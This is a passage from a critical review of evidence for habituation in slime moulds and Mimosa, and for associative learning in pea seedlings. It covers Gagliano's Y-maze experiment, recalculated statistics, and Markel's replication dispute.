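Slime moulds have no quick reflex to count, so Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, measured how reluctantly *Physarum* crossed a bridge that contained something bitter. Each slime mould sat on a disc of food, and a 13-millimetre bridge of agar jelly led to a second disc of food. The team first gave 416 slime moulds a plain bridge to accustom them to the apparatus, and the 410 that crossed it entered the experiment.

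Once a day for five days, 140 slime moulds crossed a bridge with quinine, 70 crossed one with caffeine and 200 crossed a plain one. The team chose 4 millimolar quinine, a concentration at which a slime mould usually stops for several hours before going on. At higher concentrations it turns back.

On the first day, slime moulds with a plain agar bridge entered it after about an hour and took about another hour to cross. Those with quinine on the bridge entered after two and a half hours and took four hours to cross, in a thin strand that minimised contact with it. Those with caffeine took almost five hours to enter but then crossed as quickly as those on plain agar.

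Over the five days, the quinine group's crossing speed roughly doubled, and both trained groups entered the bridge sooner and spread more widely over it. The control group hardly changed, apart from entering slightly sooner, so practice at crossing bridges does not explain the improvement.

On the sixth day, the team gave some of the trained slime moulds their usual repellent and others the unfamiliar one. Those given the usual repellent were much less averse to it than controls that had never been exposed to it, though the quinine group still crossed somewhat slowly and the caffeine group still entered late. Those given the unfamiliar repellent were as averse to it as untrained slime moulds, so general exhaustion cannot explain the weaker aversion to the usual one.

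All the slime moulds then crossed plain bridges for two days. On the ninth day, the quinine group reacted to quinine as strongly as it had at the start. The caffeine group's reaction recovered only partly, as it entered a caffeine bridge sooner than it had on the first day and sooner than control slime moulds did. Since the revised list requires only partial recovery, both groups meet that requirement.

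Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, reproduced the decline at Waseda University. They used weaker quinine, 0.5 millimolar, and trained the slime moulds for four days. One pictured slime mould took 285 minutes to cross on the first day and 150 on the fourth, while a control took 110 minutes on both. They did not test a second repellent or include days of recovery, so the study independently confirms the decline but not its specificity or reversal. They caution that they use "habituation" because earlier reports on *Physarum* did, not in its original psychological sense.

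They were mainly interested in the tubes that carry fluid around the cell. During training, these tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh. On the fifth day they cut some networks into three parts, let the wounds heal and tested the slime moulds again. The cut slime moulds behaved as if they were less habituated. In the pictured examples, a cut slime mould took 185 minutes to cross quinine, while an intact one took 130. On plain agar the cut one was slightly faster, taking 85 minutes against 105, which suggests that the injury had not simply slowed it down.

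### Memory or tolerance?

Two slime moulds that touch can fuse into one. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, fused habituated slime moulds with others that had never been exposed to the repellent. The unexposed slime moulds then showed the reduced aversion too, if the fusion had lasted long enough. This happened even when only a minority of the fused slime moulds were habituated.

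The transfer suggests that something in the cell's fluid carries the effect. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, proposed that it might be the repellent itself. They fed slime moulds salted oat jelly for six days, after which the slime moulds crossed a salty bridge without hesitation. By then their sodium content was about ten times that of controls, and those with more sodium showed less aversion. Once back on unsalted food, the slime moulds expelled most of the sodium over two or three days, the same period in which slime moulds in earlier experiments had regained their aversion.

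The effect also survived dormancy. A slime mould that dries out turns into a hard, inactive mass, which can revive when wetted. Boussard and colleagues dried trained and untrained slime moulds, stored them for a month and revived them. Within 24 hours, 94 of 100 pieces from trained slime moulds crossed a salty bridge, compared with 54 of 98 from untrained ones. The trained ones still contained extra sodium.

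To test the hypothesis directly, the team placed a drop of salt water on untrained slime moulds and let them absorb it for two hours. These slime moulds then expanded faster across a salty surface than ones that had absorbed pure water, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to begin, the team's other measure of aversion. CNRS's *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* (2019), a press release from the French national research centre, claims that slime moulds treated this way behaved like ones with six days of training. The team's results support the weaker claim that absorbing salt imitates part of the effect of training.

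This makes it hard to tell learning from chemical tolerance. For example, a regular drinker may stagger less than they used to because they have learned to compensate for the alcohol, or because their liver has started to break it down faster. Both changes are persistent, useful and due to experience, so the broad definition of learning that Gershman and colleagues begin with would cover both, although most people would call only the first one learning.

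Tolerance could also pass the tests that Boisseau and colleagues used. A slime mould that had absorbed quinine might tolerate quinine but still avoid caffeine, so its tolerance would be specific. Its avoidance of quinine would return as it got rid of the quinine. Boussard and colleagues suggest that the slime mould may absorb quinine and caffeine as it does salt, but they measured only sodium.

The mechanism suggested for salt habituation in slime moulds is closer to tolerance than to the one proposed for *Stentor*. Sodium outside a slime mould slows it by changing the voltage across its membrane, and sodium inside may restore that voltage. If so, the slime mould moves normally because the salt disturbs it less. A habituated *Stentor* receives the same tap as before but is thought to have altered its receptors.

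Dishabituation would be a better test. If a flash of light made a trained slime mould avoid salt again at once, while the sodium was still inside it, tolerance could not easily explain the change. Yoneoka and Takamatsu say the earlier slime mould studies met seven of the criteria for habituation, including dishabituation. If that result holds up, it is evidence that something besides absorbed repellent is involved. The experiment with cut tubes also suggests this, because cutting a network need not remove any quinine from the cell. A decisive experiment would measure the repellent inside the same slime moulds before and after the dishabituating stimulus.

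Absorption is also not the only simple explanation. Nishi and colleagues built a mathematical model of the bridge experiment in which fluid pressure moves the tip of the slime mould:

dℓ/dt = γ(pᵣ − p_f).

Here ℓ is the position of the tip, pᵣ is the pressure at the rear, p_f is the pressure at the front and γ is a constant. Quinine changes the chemistry at the front, which alters the pressure there. The change diffuses slowly to the rear, and each simulated day starts with the pressures from the end of the previous one. With suitable values, the model reproduced both the faster crossings and the recovery after two plain bridges, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours. The fit does not show that slime moulds work this way, but it does show that a simple mechanism with no store of quinine can produce both effects.

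There is therefore good evidence that *Physarum* changes reversibly with experience, but weaker evidence that this change is habituation in the strict sense. One group in Toulouse did most of this work, including the fusion and absorption studies, which no independent laboratory appears to have repeated.

### Mimosa

Experiments on *Mimosa* are much older. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier trace the first to Wilhelm Pfeffer, a nineteenth-century botanist who found that leaflets became less sensitive when he stimulated them repeatedly. Jagadish Chandra Bose later confirmed this with an automated apparatus. He also found that a leaflet needed enough rest before it would close again, which one would expect from fatigue as much as from habituation.

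In 1965, Holmes and Gruenberg tried to rule out fatigue. They let drops of water fall on a plant until its leaflets stopped closing, then touched the leaflets with a finger. The leaflets closed, so they could evidently still move. But a finger may well be a stronger stimulus than a drop of water, and a partly tired leaflet might respond only to the stronger one. Philip Applewhite detached leaflets from the plant and tested them in water. They habituated more slowly when the intervals between stimuli were longer, as animals do, but he could not demonstrate dishabituation.

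The best-known modern experiment appears in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters* (2014), by Monica Gagliano and colleagues. They dropped potted Mimosa plants about 15 centimetres, 60 times in a row, with a few seconds between drops. The leaflets closed at first, but reopened and stayed open as the drops continued. They closed again when the researchers shook the plants. The effect was stronger in plants grown in dim light, where losing light by folding the leaves matters more. After about a month undisturbed, the plants still kept their leaflets open when dropped.

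Robert Biegler disputed the result in 2018 in *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica*, and Gagliano, Abramson and a colleague defended it the same year in *Plants learn and remember*. The shaking test has the same weakness as the finger test, because a shake may be a stronger stimulus than a drop. It also tests specificity, whereas to show dishabituation the leaflets would have to close at the next drop after the shake.

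Drops a few seconds apart leave little time for sensory adaptation to wear off. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier point out that nobody has tested *Mimosa* over a wide range of intervals, and that without such data it is difficult to tell adaptation from habituation. The month-long retention is the best evidence against both fatigue and ordinary sensory adaptation, since neither should last nearly that long. The case for learning in the dropping experiment therefore depends heavily on that one result.

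In 2016, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier called for an independent laboratory to repeat the dropping experiment, partly because some earlier results on learning in *Mimosa* had failed to replicate. No laboratory appears to have done so, and the 2018 exchange is not a substitute for a replication. Several laboratories have found that *Mimosa* leaflets respond less to repeated stimulation, but only Gagliano's has reported that the effect lasts a month.

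### Why a declining response does not show reinforcement

Habituation always weakens a response, whether the stimulus is good, bad or neutral. People who work in a bakery stop noticing the smell of bread, and people who live beside a drain stop noticing its smell. If habituation were a form of reinforcement, defining valence by reinforcement would imply that the smell of bread is unpleasant because people get used to it.

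Habituation can also act on reinforcers. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the standard list of habituation's characteristics to animals that work for a reward. It predicts that an animal's response rate will fall within a session as the reward is repeated, and will be higher again at the start of the next session after a long break. The reward first strengthens the behaviour, and habituation then makes the reward less effective.

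A defender of learning in *Stentor* might still argue that its habituation is instrumental. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that contraction interferes with feeding in *Stentor*, and that closing the leaflets interferes with photosynthesis in *Mimosa*. Perhaps each contraction makes the cell miss some food, and that loss makes it less likely to contract again. The consequences of contracting would then weaken the tendency to contract, as reading (b) of the definition requires.

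Evidence from *Stentor* counts against the idea that losing food by contracting drives the decline. If it did, cells that contracted more often should have habituated faster, because they would have lost food more often. Wood found that habituation depended on the number of taps, not the number of contractions. The Harvard team found almost no correlation (0.07) between a cell's initial tendency to contract and how soon it habituated. The lost food may explain why natural selection favoured cells that habituate, but it does not seem to cause habituation in an individual cell.

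An instrumental account is more plausible for the slime mould experiments, because every crossing of the bitter bridge ended at food. The slime moulds might have crossed faster because food had followed earlier crossings, or because quinine had become a signal for food. Habituation to only one of the two repellents would not rule this out, since food had followed only that one. Boussard and colleagues paired repellent and food even more closely by mixing the salt into the food. A group that met the repellent just as often but never near food would help to separate these possibilities. Until someone tests such a group, faster crossing is not evidence that food reinforced anything. Boisseau and colleagues themselves leave open whether slime moulds can learn associations.

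Habituation also occurs in human kidney cells, which few people would regard as candidates for pleasure or pain. Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, gave these cells a protein that made them respond electrically to light. The response shrank with repeated light, recovered when the light stopped, and depended on the light's frequency and intensity. If habituation were enough for valence, these cells would have it, but the reinforcement definition does not imply this because the cells' response was not strengthened or weakened by its consequences.

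## The pea seedling experiment of 2016

Habituation involves only one stimulus. The best-known claim that a plant can learn to associate two stimuli comes from Monica Gagliano, who had also led the *Mimosa* dropping experiment. In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues reported that pea seedlings learned to use moving air as a sign of where light would appear. They called this the first unequivocal evidence that plants learn by association.

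### The maze and the training

Each seedling grew in a small pot beneath a Y-shaped plastic pipe, which was about 10 centimetres tall and forked 6.5 centimetres above its base. The team could attach a blue LED light and a small fan to either arm. The blue light was the US, because pea seedlings grow towards it without training. The moving air was the CS.

For the first five to eight days, the seedlings received eight hours of white light a day. The team then moved 45 of them into individual mazes and kept them in darkness except for blue light during training. Sessions started at 09:00, 12:00 and 15:00 on three successive days. In each session, the fan ran for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan and stayed on for 60 minutes, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes.

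A coin toss assigned each seedling to one of two kinds of training. In the same-arm group, the fan and the light were always on the same arm of the maze. In the opposite-arm group, they were always on different arms. In both groups, moving air therefore predicted which arm the light would come from.

The side of the light varied between sessions, so only the fan indicated where it would appear next. Every seedling had the same sequence: left, right, left on the first day; left, right, right on the second; and right, left, left on the third. Gagliano and colleagues intended to light each side equally often, but nine sessions cannot be divided evenly between two sides. The light appeared five times on the left and four on the right, so the left, which was lit last, also received more light overall.

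### Testing the fan against the last light

By the end of training, the seedlings were about a centimetre below the fork and would have to grow into one arm or the other during the next day. The team again tossed coins to decide which seedlings to test. It left 19 undisturbed in the dark as controls and gave the other 26 three 90-minute sessions of the fan without light. At 09:00 the following morning, 40 hours after the last light went off, two observers checked which arm each seedling had entered. One judged the direction and read out the seedling's number, and the other, who had set up the test, wrote the result beside the seedling's treatment.

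Gagliano and colleagues had to separate learning from phototropism. A seedling whose last light came from the left might keep growing left without having learned anything about the fan. If the fan also predicted light on the left, nobody could tell why the seedling had grown that way. The team therefore wanted the fan to predict light on the arm opposite the last light.

According to their main text, they put the fan opposite the last light for the same-arm group and on the same side as the last light for the opposite-arm group. A seedling that had learned should therefore grow towards the fan in the first group and away from it in the second, which in both cases means away from the last light.

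In their Methods section, however, they describe the reverse. The fan is on the side of the last light for the same-arm group and opposite it for the opposite-arm group. With that arrangement, the fan would predict light where the last light had been, so learning and phototropism would lead to the same arm. This would defeat the purpose they give in the next sentence for the fan's placement.

The published statistics fit only the main text. If the 8 same-arm seedlings that followed the fan had been growing towards the last light, the comparison with the controls would give a P value of about 0.046 instead of the published 0.0027. Kasey Markel, a plant biologist who later tried and failed to replicate the experiment, also understood the placement as the main text describes it. The Methods passage is probably a mistake, but if it were accurate, the experiment would mean something very different.

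### Where the seedlings grew

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last appeared. In the same-arm group, 8 of the 13 tested seedlings (62%) grew towards the fan. In the opposite-arm group, 9 of 13 (69%) grew away from it. Altogether, 17 of the 26 tested seedlings grew into the arm where the fan predicted light, and the other 9 grew into the arm where the light had last appeared.

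Using two kinds of training was a good way to control for innate preferences. Neither an attraction nor an aversion to moving air can alone explain why most seedlings in one group grew towards the fan and most in the other grew away from it.

Gagliano and colleagues conclude that the seedlings anticipated both when and where the light would come. But they measured only where each seedling ended up, so they have no evidence about when. They avoided measuring growth during the experiment because that would have exposed the seedlings to extra light and touch. Researchers at the University of Murcia object that the opaque mazes hid the seedlings' behaviour throughout, which they think makes it impossible to accept or reject the claim of learning. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an experimenter can learn a lot from final positions with the right comparison groups. But a recording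 would have shown whether the seedlings turned when the fan came on or had already begun to lean one way before the test.

### Training at different times of day

In the second experiment, Gagliano and colleagues tested whether learning depended on a plant's internal clock. They used 83 new seedlings and only the same-arm training. They grew the seedlings with 12 hours of light and warmth (21 °C) followed by 12 hours of darkness and cooler air (17 °C), but started this artificial day at different times for different groups. During training, the seedlings were in darkness between light exposures, so the temperature cycle had to keep their clocks synchronized with the artificial day.

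All the groups had their sessions between 09:00 and 17:00. These hours fell within the artificial day for the "Light" group, partly outside it for the "Light-Dark" group, and entirely outside it for the "Dark" group. The team used two sequences of light, one ending on the left and one on the right, and assigned them by coin toss. On the test day, the fan ran on the side opposite the last light.

| Group | Tested seedlings that grew towards the fan | Undisturbed seedlings that grew towards the last light |
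|---|---|---|
| Light | 11 of 18 (61%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Light-Dark | 8 of 17 (47%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Dark | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The Light group gave much the same result as the first experiment. In the other two groups, the tested seedlings did not differ significantly from the undisturbed ones. (The reported P value for the Light-Dark group is 0.769. The reported percentages give 1.0, which leads to the same conclusion.) Gagliano and colleagues infer that peas learn only during their day, when light would normally be available.

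The undisturbed seedlings make this inference doubtful. In the Light-Dark group, they no longer followed the last light, and in the Dark group they followed it less reliably. If light does not consistently direct growth, it cannot serve as a US, and the experiment cannot show whether the seedlings can learn at that hour. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues later wrote in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that light was not an effective US in these two groups, so no learning could be shown.

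Another possibility is that the seedlings learned but did not show it. Gagliano (2017), in *The mind of plants*, suggests that seedlings tested outside their daylight hours might have defaulted to growing towards where they last received light, because searching for light at night uses energy and may bring none in return. In the Dark group, 12 of the 15 tested seedlings grew that way, which fits this suggestion, but only 9 of 17 did in the Light-Dark group, which does not.

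### What the comparison with controls shows

Gagliano and colleagues compared tested and undisturbed seedlings with Fisher's exact test, a method suited to small groups. Of the 23 seedlings with same-arm training, 8 grew away from the last light, and all 8 were among the 13 that had the fan on the test day. If the fan made no difference, those 8 could have been any of the 23. The probability that all of them would be among the 13 is

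C(13, 8) / C(23, 8) = 1,287 / 490,314 ≈ 0.0026,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k seedlings out of n. The two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, which brings the total to the published 0.0027. For opposite-arm training, the same method compares 9 of 13 tested seedlings with none of 9 controls and gives the published 0.0017.

These small probabilities are good evidence that running the fan on the test day changed where the seedlings grew, but they do not show that the change was due to learning. Moving air might instead have disrupted growth towards the last light, in which case about half of the tested seedlings would have ended up in each arm. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia" and points out that it would explain the published results.

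The disruption explanation is biologically plausible. Air from a fan moves a seedling, and Gagliano and colleagues themselves note that auxin, a plant hormone, may help combine the effects of light and mechanical stimulation on the direction of growth.

Comparing the tested seedlings with the undisturbed ones cannot separate learning from disruption. If disruption made the tested seedlings grow left or right at random, about half would grow into the arm that none of the undisturbed seedlings grew into. By this report's calculation, the comparison would then give a P value below 0.05, the usual threshold, about 87% of the time for the same-arm group and 71% of the time for the opposite-arm group.

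If the seedlings learned, clearly more than half of those tested should grow where the fan predicts light. Gagliano and colleagues did not report a test of this more specific prediction. The last column below, again calculated for this report, gives the probability that at least as many seedlings as were observed would grow in the predicted direction if each was equally likely to enter either arm.

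| Tested seedlings | Grew where the fan predicted light | Published P against controls | One-sided P against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-arm group | 8 of 13 | 0.0027 | 0.29 |
| Opposite-arm group | 9 of 13 | 0.0017 | 0.13 |
| Both groups in the first experiment | 17 of 26 | None | 0.08 |
| Light group in the second experiment | 11 of 18 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| All three groups | 28 of 44 | None | 0.048 |

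None of the groups differs significantly from an even split on its own. The three groups together give a p-value just below 0.05, but only in a one-sided test. Gagliano and colleagues used two-sided tests throughout, and the two-sided p-value is 0.096.

The experiment was also too small to rule out learning. If training really led 65% of peas to grow where the fan predicted light, a test of 26 seedlings against an even split would miss the effect more often than not. An experimenter would need to test roughly 70 seedlings to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

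### Which benchmark is right

The right benchmark depends on how seedlings grow when the fan is running but they have learned nothing about it. If moving air has no effect of its own, they should all grow towards the last light, so the undisturbed seedlings are the benchmark and even 8 of 13 growing the other way is impressive. If moving air disrupts growth, the benchmark is an even split, and 8 of 13 is unremarkable.

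Gagliano herself first used the even split as her benchmark. She told the journalist Marta Zaraska that she thought the experiment had produced nothing and had gone into the laboratory to dismantle it when she realised that the peas were doing what she had hoped for. Zaraska explains in *Garden Greenery is Brainier Than You Think* that the team had expected random growth because researchers usually assume it in maze studies with animals, and had not allowed for peas growing towards light. Changing the benchmark was reasonable once all the controls had grown towards where the light had last been. But Gagliano changed it after seeing the results, and her conclusion depended on the change.

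Surprisingly, every control grew into the arm where light had last shone. Mannie Liscum, who studies phototropism at the University of Missouri, expected an even split from them too. He explains in Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think* that seedlings left in darkness straighten up in response to gravity, so they should reach the fork growing vertically and enter either arm at random. Markel (2020) adds in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* that dark-grown seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cabbage, have barely begun to bend after an hour of light. He also notes that the light in a Y-maze comes mostly from above, which should make the bending slower and weaker.

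On the other hand, all 29 undisturbed seedlings trained during their day, including those in the Light group, grew towards the last light, which could hardly happen by luck. In the first experiment, the last light was always on the left, so something else in the room that favoured the left could have had the same effect. The second experiment used both sides, and all 10 controls in the Light group still followed the light. Gagliano and colleagues also cite earlier work on maize in which young shoots retained a stable memory of the direction of light. Peas may do the same, but this would be a lasting effect of light and would not involve the fan.

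### Could the fan have disrupted growth?

In one of two pilot experiments, Gagliano and colleagues kept the blue light on the same arm throughout, and all 10 seedlings grew into that arm. This showed that blue light kept on one side could direct their growth, but it did not show whether the last hour of light would outweigh earlier light from the other side.

In the other pilot, 30 seedlings had a light on both arms and a fan on one. The fan had no significant effect on which arm they entered (P = 0.796). This is evidence against a strong innate attraction or aversion to moving air, but it is little evidence about whether the fan disrupts directional growth. With equal lights on both sides, the seedlings had no single direction of growth to disrupt, so they should have split about evenly whether or not the fan was disruptive.

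The Dark group in the second experiment is some evidence against the idea that moving air disrupted growth towards the last light. The fan ran on the arm opposite that light, yet 12 of 15 tested seedlings grew towards the light, compared with 7 of 10 controls. If moving air always disrupted this growth, about half the seedlings should have grown towards the light, and the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.02 (calculated for this report). But peas evidently respond differently to light at night, and may respond differently to moving air too, so the result does not rule out disruption during the day, when the seedlings appeared to learn.

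To settle the question, an experimenter would need the unpaired control that Abramson and Levin recommend, with the unpaired seedlings also exposed to the fan on the test day. If the trained seedlings grew as they did because of what the fan had predicted, the unpaired seedlings should grow toward the side where they last had light, as the undisturbed ones did. If the fan disrupts growth, the unpaired seedlings should split about evenly between the two sides.

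Separating the fan and the light in time would be difficult on the existing schedule, because together they would take up two and a half hours of every three-hour cycle, so one would always closely follow the other. A simpler solution is to keep the timing but randomly vary whether the fan is on the same arm as the light or the opposite one. The fan would then predict that light was coming but not where, and the maze only measures where seedlings grow. Always putting the fan on the unlit arm would not work as a control, because seedlings might learn that light comes from the other side, which is what Gagliano and colleagues trained the opposite-arm group to do.

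Gagliano and colleagues could have learned a lot from their existing groups by testing half of each with the fan on the other arm. For those seedlings, the fan would have predicted light on the side of the last light, so learning and phototropism together should have made nearly all of them grow that way. Disruption would still have produced an even split. Their Methods section actually describes this fan placement. If that description were correct after all, about a third of the tested seedlings would have grown away from both the last light and the light that the fan predicted, and the results would favour disruption over learning.

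Gagliano and colleagues suggest presenting the fan and light far apart or in the opposite order, but as future research on how timing affects learning. They do not mention that groups trained in these ways might be needed to establish that learning happened.

### What kind of learning it would be

If a better-controlled experiment confirmed the result, it would show Pavlovian conditioning in a plant. This would matter only for reading (a) of the reinforcement definition, under which a state is valenced if it can serve as an unconditioned stimulus.

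The experiment gives no comparable support to reading (b), on which a state is valenced if it changes the frequency of the behaviour that produces it. The timer and the sequence of sides determined when and where the light came on, whatever a seedling did. No seedling had entered either arm before the test day, and the arms were unlit during the test. Growing into an arm therefore never had a consequence that could make a seedling more likely to do it. Mallatt and colleagues likewise classify the claimed learning as Pavlovian.

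During training, a seedling that leaned towards the predicted side before the light came on may have benefited by catching slightly more light. An experimenter with transparent mazes could adapt Sheffield's method with dogs and cancel the light whenever a seedling leaned towards the predicted side in advance. If seedlings still came to lean that way, the extra light could not be the reason. To look for instrumental conditioning, the experimenter would instead switch on the light only when the seedling leaned to a chosen side.

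## Attempts to repeat the pea result, and earlier conditioning studies in plants

Psychologists had been trying to condition plants for half a century before Gagliano trained her peas. Most used *Mimosa*. Adelman (2018), in *On the Conditioning of Plants*, reviewed these experiments and found that only some had seemed to work. Mallatt and colleagues, summarising the review, note that nobody had replicated any of the successes.

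### The Mimosa experiments

Holmes and Gruenberg may have made the first formal attempt in 1965, in the same study that tested *Mimosa* with water drops and a finger. According to Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, Holmes and Gruenberg paired a light touch on a leaflet (the CS) with an electric shock to the base of the plant (the US). Four days of pairings produced no conditioned responses. Holmes and Yost also failed to condition *Mimosa* a year later.

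These failures don't show that *Mimosa* cannot learn, because many early experimenters used timings from animal studies, and a plant may need longer stimuli and gaps. Markel credits Gagliano and colleagues with lengthening the schedule to suit a plant.

The first reported success was Haney's, with a change in lighting as the conditioned stimulus and a touch as the unconditioned stimulus. Some plants came to respond to the change in lighting, but Haney had no control groups. *Mimosa* leaflets droop as dusk approaches and rise at dawn, so some movement after a change in light is normal. Repeated touching might also have caused sensitisation. Haney needed one group that received only the change in light and another that received the light and the touch separately.

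Armus repeated the experiment in 1970 and improved it by including a backward conditioning group, in which the touch came before the change in light. These plants received both stimuli as often as the trained plants did, but the change in light could not signal that a touch was coming. But in the same year, Levy and three colleagues, including Holmes, failed to reproduce Haney's result, and Abramson and Chicas-Mosier think this casts doubt on Armus's result too.

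Abramson and Chicas-Mosier also describe an experiment by a researcher named Thomas, which they knew of only through personal communication. Thomas switched on the growth chamber's light as the CS and touched selected leaflets as the US. Leaflets that received the two together showed conditioning, compared with leaflets that received light alone or "alternating stimulation". If the alternating group received light and touch at separate times, it was close to an unpaired control, and this would be the best of the early experiments. But they still want it repeated with controls for pseudoconditioning, and Thomas did not publish the design, so other researchers cannot check it.

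There was even less work on other plants. Abramson and his colleagues recorded electrical activity from the leaves of a *Philodendron*, a common houseplant, after six hours of constant light, constant darkness, or light and darkness alternating every minute. The groups differed in a later test in the dark, but the team did not interpret the differences as learning.

Before 2016, the evidence for conditioning in plants consisted of a few positive results with missing or doubtful controls, and several negative results. The pea experiment was better designed than most earlier studies, and easier to repeat because Gagliano and colleagues published a detailed protocol.

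### Markel's replication

Kasey Markel, a graduate student at the University of California, Davis, began planning a replication in 2017. He told Discover that he emailed Gagliano six times before, during and after the experiment and got no reply. Gagliano said she missed the messages during a period when she was often away. Markel therefore worked from the published article and chose his own lights and fans. He also adopted improvements that two biologists, Andrew Zink and Robyn Crook, had suggested in online comments on the article.

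He kept the original training schedule but randomly assigned each plant to either the original sequence of left and right or its mirror image, so the last light came from the left for some plants and from the right for others. In Gagliano's first experiment, it had always come from the left.

He also added three groups that had no fan during training. Their light moved between the arms on the usual schedule. On the test day, one group had no fan, one had a fan opposite the last light, and one had a fan beside it.

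| Training | Fan on the test day | Plants started | Plants counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | Opposite the last light | 95 | 61 |
| Fan and light on the same arm | None | 95 | 60 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | Beside the last light | 65 | 42 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | None | 65 | 40 |
| Light only | None | 50 | 27 |
| Light only | Opposite the last light | 70 | 30 |
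| Light only | Beside the last light | 40 | 23 |

Markel counted 283 of 480 plants and excluded the other 41%. Most of the excluded plants had either entered an arm before the test day or still not entered one by the end of it. He also dropped a few whose light or fan had come unplugged. The four main groups lost similar shares of their plants, between 35% and 38% each. A large difference between groups could have distorted the comparison.

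Gagliano and colleagues moved 45 seedlings into mazes for their first experiment, reported a direction for all 45, and do not mention any exclusions. Either their seedlings grew far more evenly than Markel's, or the researchers left some out without saying so. Unreported exclusions would matter because an experimenter who decides which plants to exclude after seeing where they grew can bias the result without meaning to.

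Markel also made the scoring fully blind, which Gagliano and colleagues had not done. He took the lights and fans off the mazes, lined the plants up in random order and left the room. An observer with no other part in the experiment then recorded a choice only if a plant had grown more than 5 millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other.

Plants tested with the fan grew much like undisturbed ones, both after training on the same arm (61 tested and 60 undisturbed plants, P = 0.335) and after training on opposite arms (42 tested and 40 undisturbed, P = 0.387). Gagliano and colleagues had found a significant difference in both comparisons.

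The undisturbed plants gave the more surprising result. In the original experiment, all of them grew towards the last light. Markel's undisturbed plants tended to do so in all three groups, but only slightly, and the tendency was significant only in the group of 60 with same-arm training (P = 0.0243). That P value implies that about 65% to 72% of the group grew towards the last light, depending on exactly how he applied the test. In the group of 27 that had never had a fan, growth did not differ significantly from an even split (P = 0.5885).

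Markel had hoped to test whether moving air disrupts growth towards the last light. His two light-only groups with a fan on the test day did not differ significantly from each other (P = 0.1713), so he found no clear attraction or aversion to the fan. He could not tell from these groups whether the fan disrupted growth towards the last light, because plants barely grew towards it even without a fan.

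Markel's airflow measurements raise a further problem for both experiments. The air moved at 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second everywhere in the maze, including the arm without the fan. It flowed down the fan's arm and up the other, so only the direction of flow distinguished them. Nobody has shown that a pea seedling below the fork responds to that difference, and without such a response it could not learn from the fan which arm would have light.

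### The dispute over the light

Gagliano and colleagues welcomed the attempt but argued that Markel's protocol could not test for learning. They wrote that an unconditioned stimulus has to produce its response every time, as food did in Pavlov's dogs. Blue light had done so in their experiment but not in Markel's, so they were not surprised that his plants showed no learning.

They suggested that stray light had affected Markel's results. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room of 5.3 square metres, while Markel's stood close together in a cabinet of 1.5 square metres, where light could leak from one maze to another or reflect off the walls.

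In a reply published the same day, Markel accepted that inconsistent growth towards the light had made learning harder to detect. But he thought Gagliano's perfect result needed more explanation than his own. Experiments on phototropism usually light a plant from one side for at least three hours, whereas these seedlings had one hour of light from one side after earlier sessions with light from the other. The tip of a growing pea also moves in slow circles, so a slight bend may not determine which arm the plant enters many hours later.

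Markel pointed out that each seedling got most of its light from the lamp in its own maze, and that stray light from neighbouring mazes was present only when that lamp was on too. He also compared a photograph of his chamber with a frame from Gagliano's video. His chamber looked much brighter, but most of the difference disappeared when he matched the images' distributions of light and dark pixels, so he concluded that the cameras accounted for most of it.

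This comparison is only weak evidence, because matching equalizes the overall brightness of the two images and so shows only how bright the background is relative to the lamps. A light meter reading from the unlit arm of a maze would have been more direct, but neither side provided one. Markel conceded that his closer spacing had produced more background light.

Markel told the journal's reviewers that he had run a pilot with the light fixed on one side, as Gagliano had, but that technical trouble with the new equipment made the data untrustworthy and he did not repeat it. He later thought he should have included a group with fixed light. Without one, nobody knows whether the light in his chamber could direct the peas' growth even under the easiest conditions.

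### Lamps, seeds and age

Cvrčková and Konrádová (2021), in *Associative learning in plants*, noticed a difference in lighting that neither side had mentioned. Before training, Gagliano's seedlings grew under cold white fluorescent tubes, while Markel's grew under a mixture of red and blue LEDs. The intensity and day length were similar, but red and blue LEDs lack parts of the spectrum that fluorescent tubes supply, including green light, which plants can detect.

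A plant's early light can affect its later behaviour. Roses grown under only red or only blue light, for example, photosynthesise less well when later exposed to strong light. Cvrčková and Konrádová therefore think the lamps may partly explain why the two experiments disagreed, especially since the seedlings then spent days in near-total darkness. They did not test this on peas, and the spectra they published came from similar lamps in their own laboratory. They also acknowledge that if learning appears only under one kind of lamp, it may not matter much to plants outside a laboratory.

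They add that Gagliano's seedlings were three to four days old and Markel's five to eight. These figures seem to be swapped. Gagliano's seedlings grew under white light for five to eight days before training, while most of Markel's emerged from the soil after three or four days in the growth chamber. Markel's seeds had already spent about six days soaking and germinating, so the seedlings' ages can't be compared directly from the published figures.

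Gagliano and Markel also used different pea cultivars. Markel could not obtain Gagliano's cultivar, Massey Gem, in the United States, so he used a close relative called Green Arrow. He argues that a trait as complex as learning would not have evolved in one cultivar, or disappeared from the other, in the few decades since they separated. That is a good reason to expect both cultivars to learn if either does, but it does not address growth towards light. Cvrčková and Konrádová note from work on tomatoes that a single mutation can greatly change how a plant responds to light, and Markel accepts that Massey Gem may follow light more strongly than Green Arrow.

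### The attempt in Murcia

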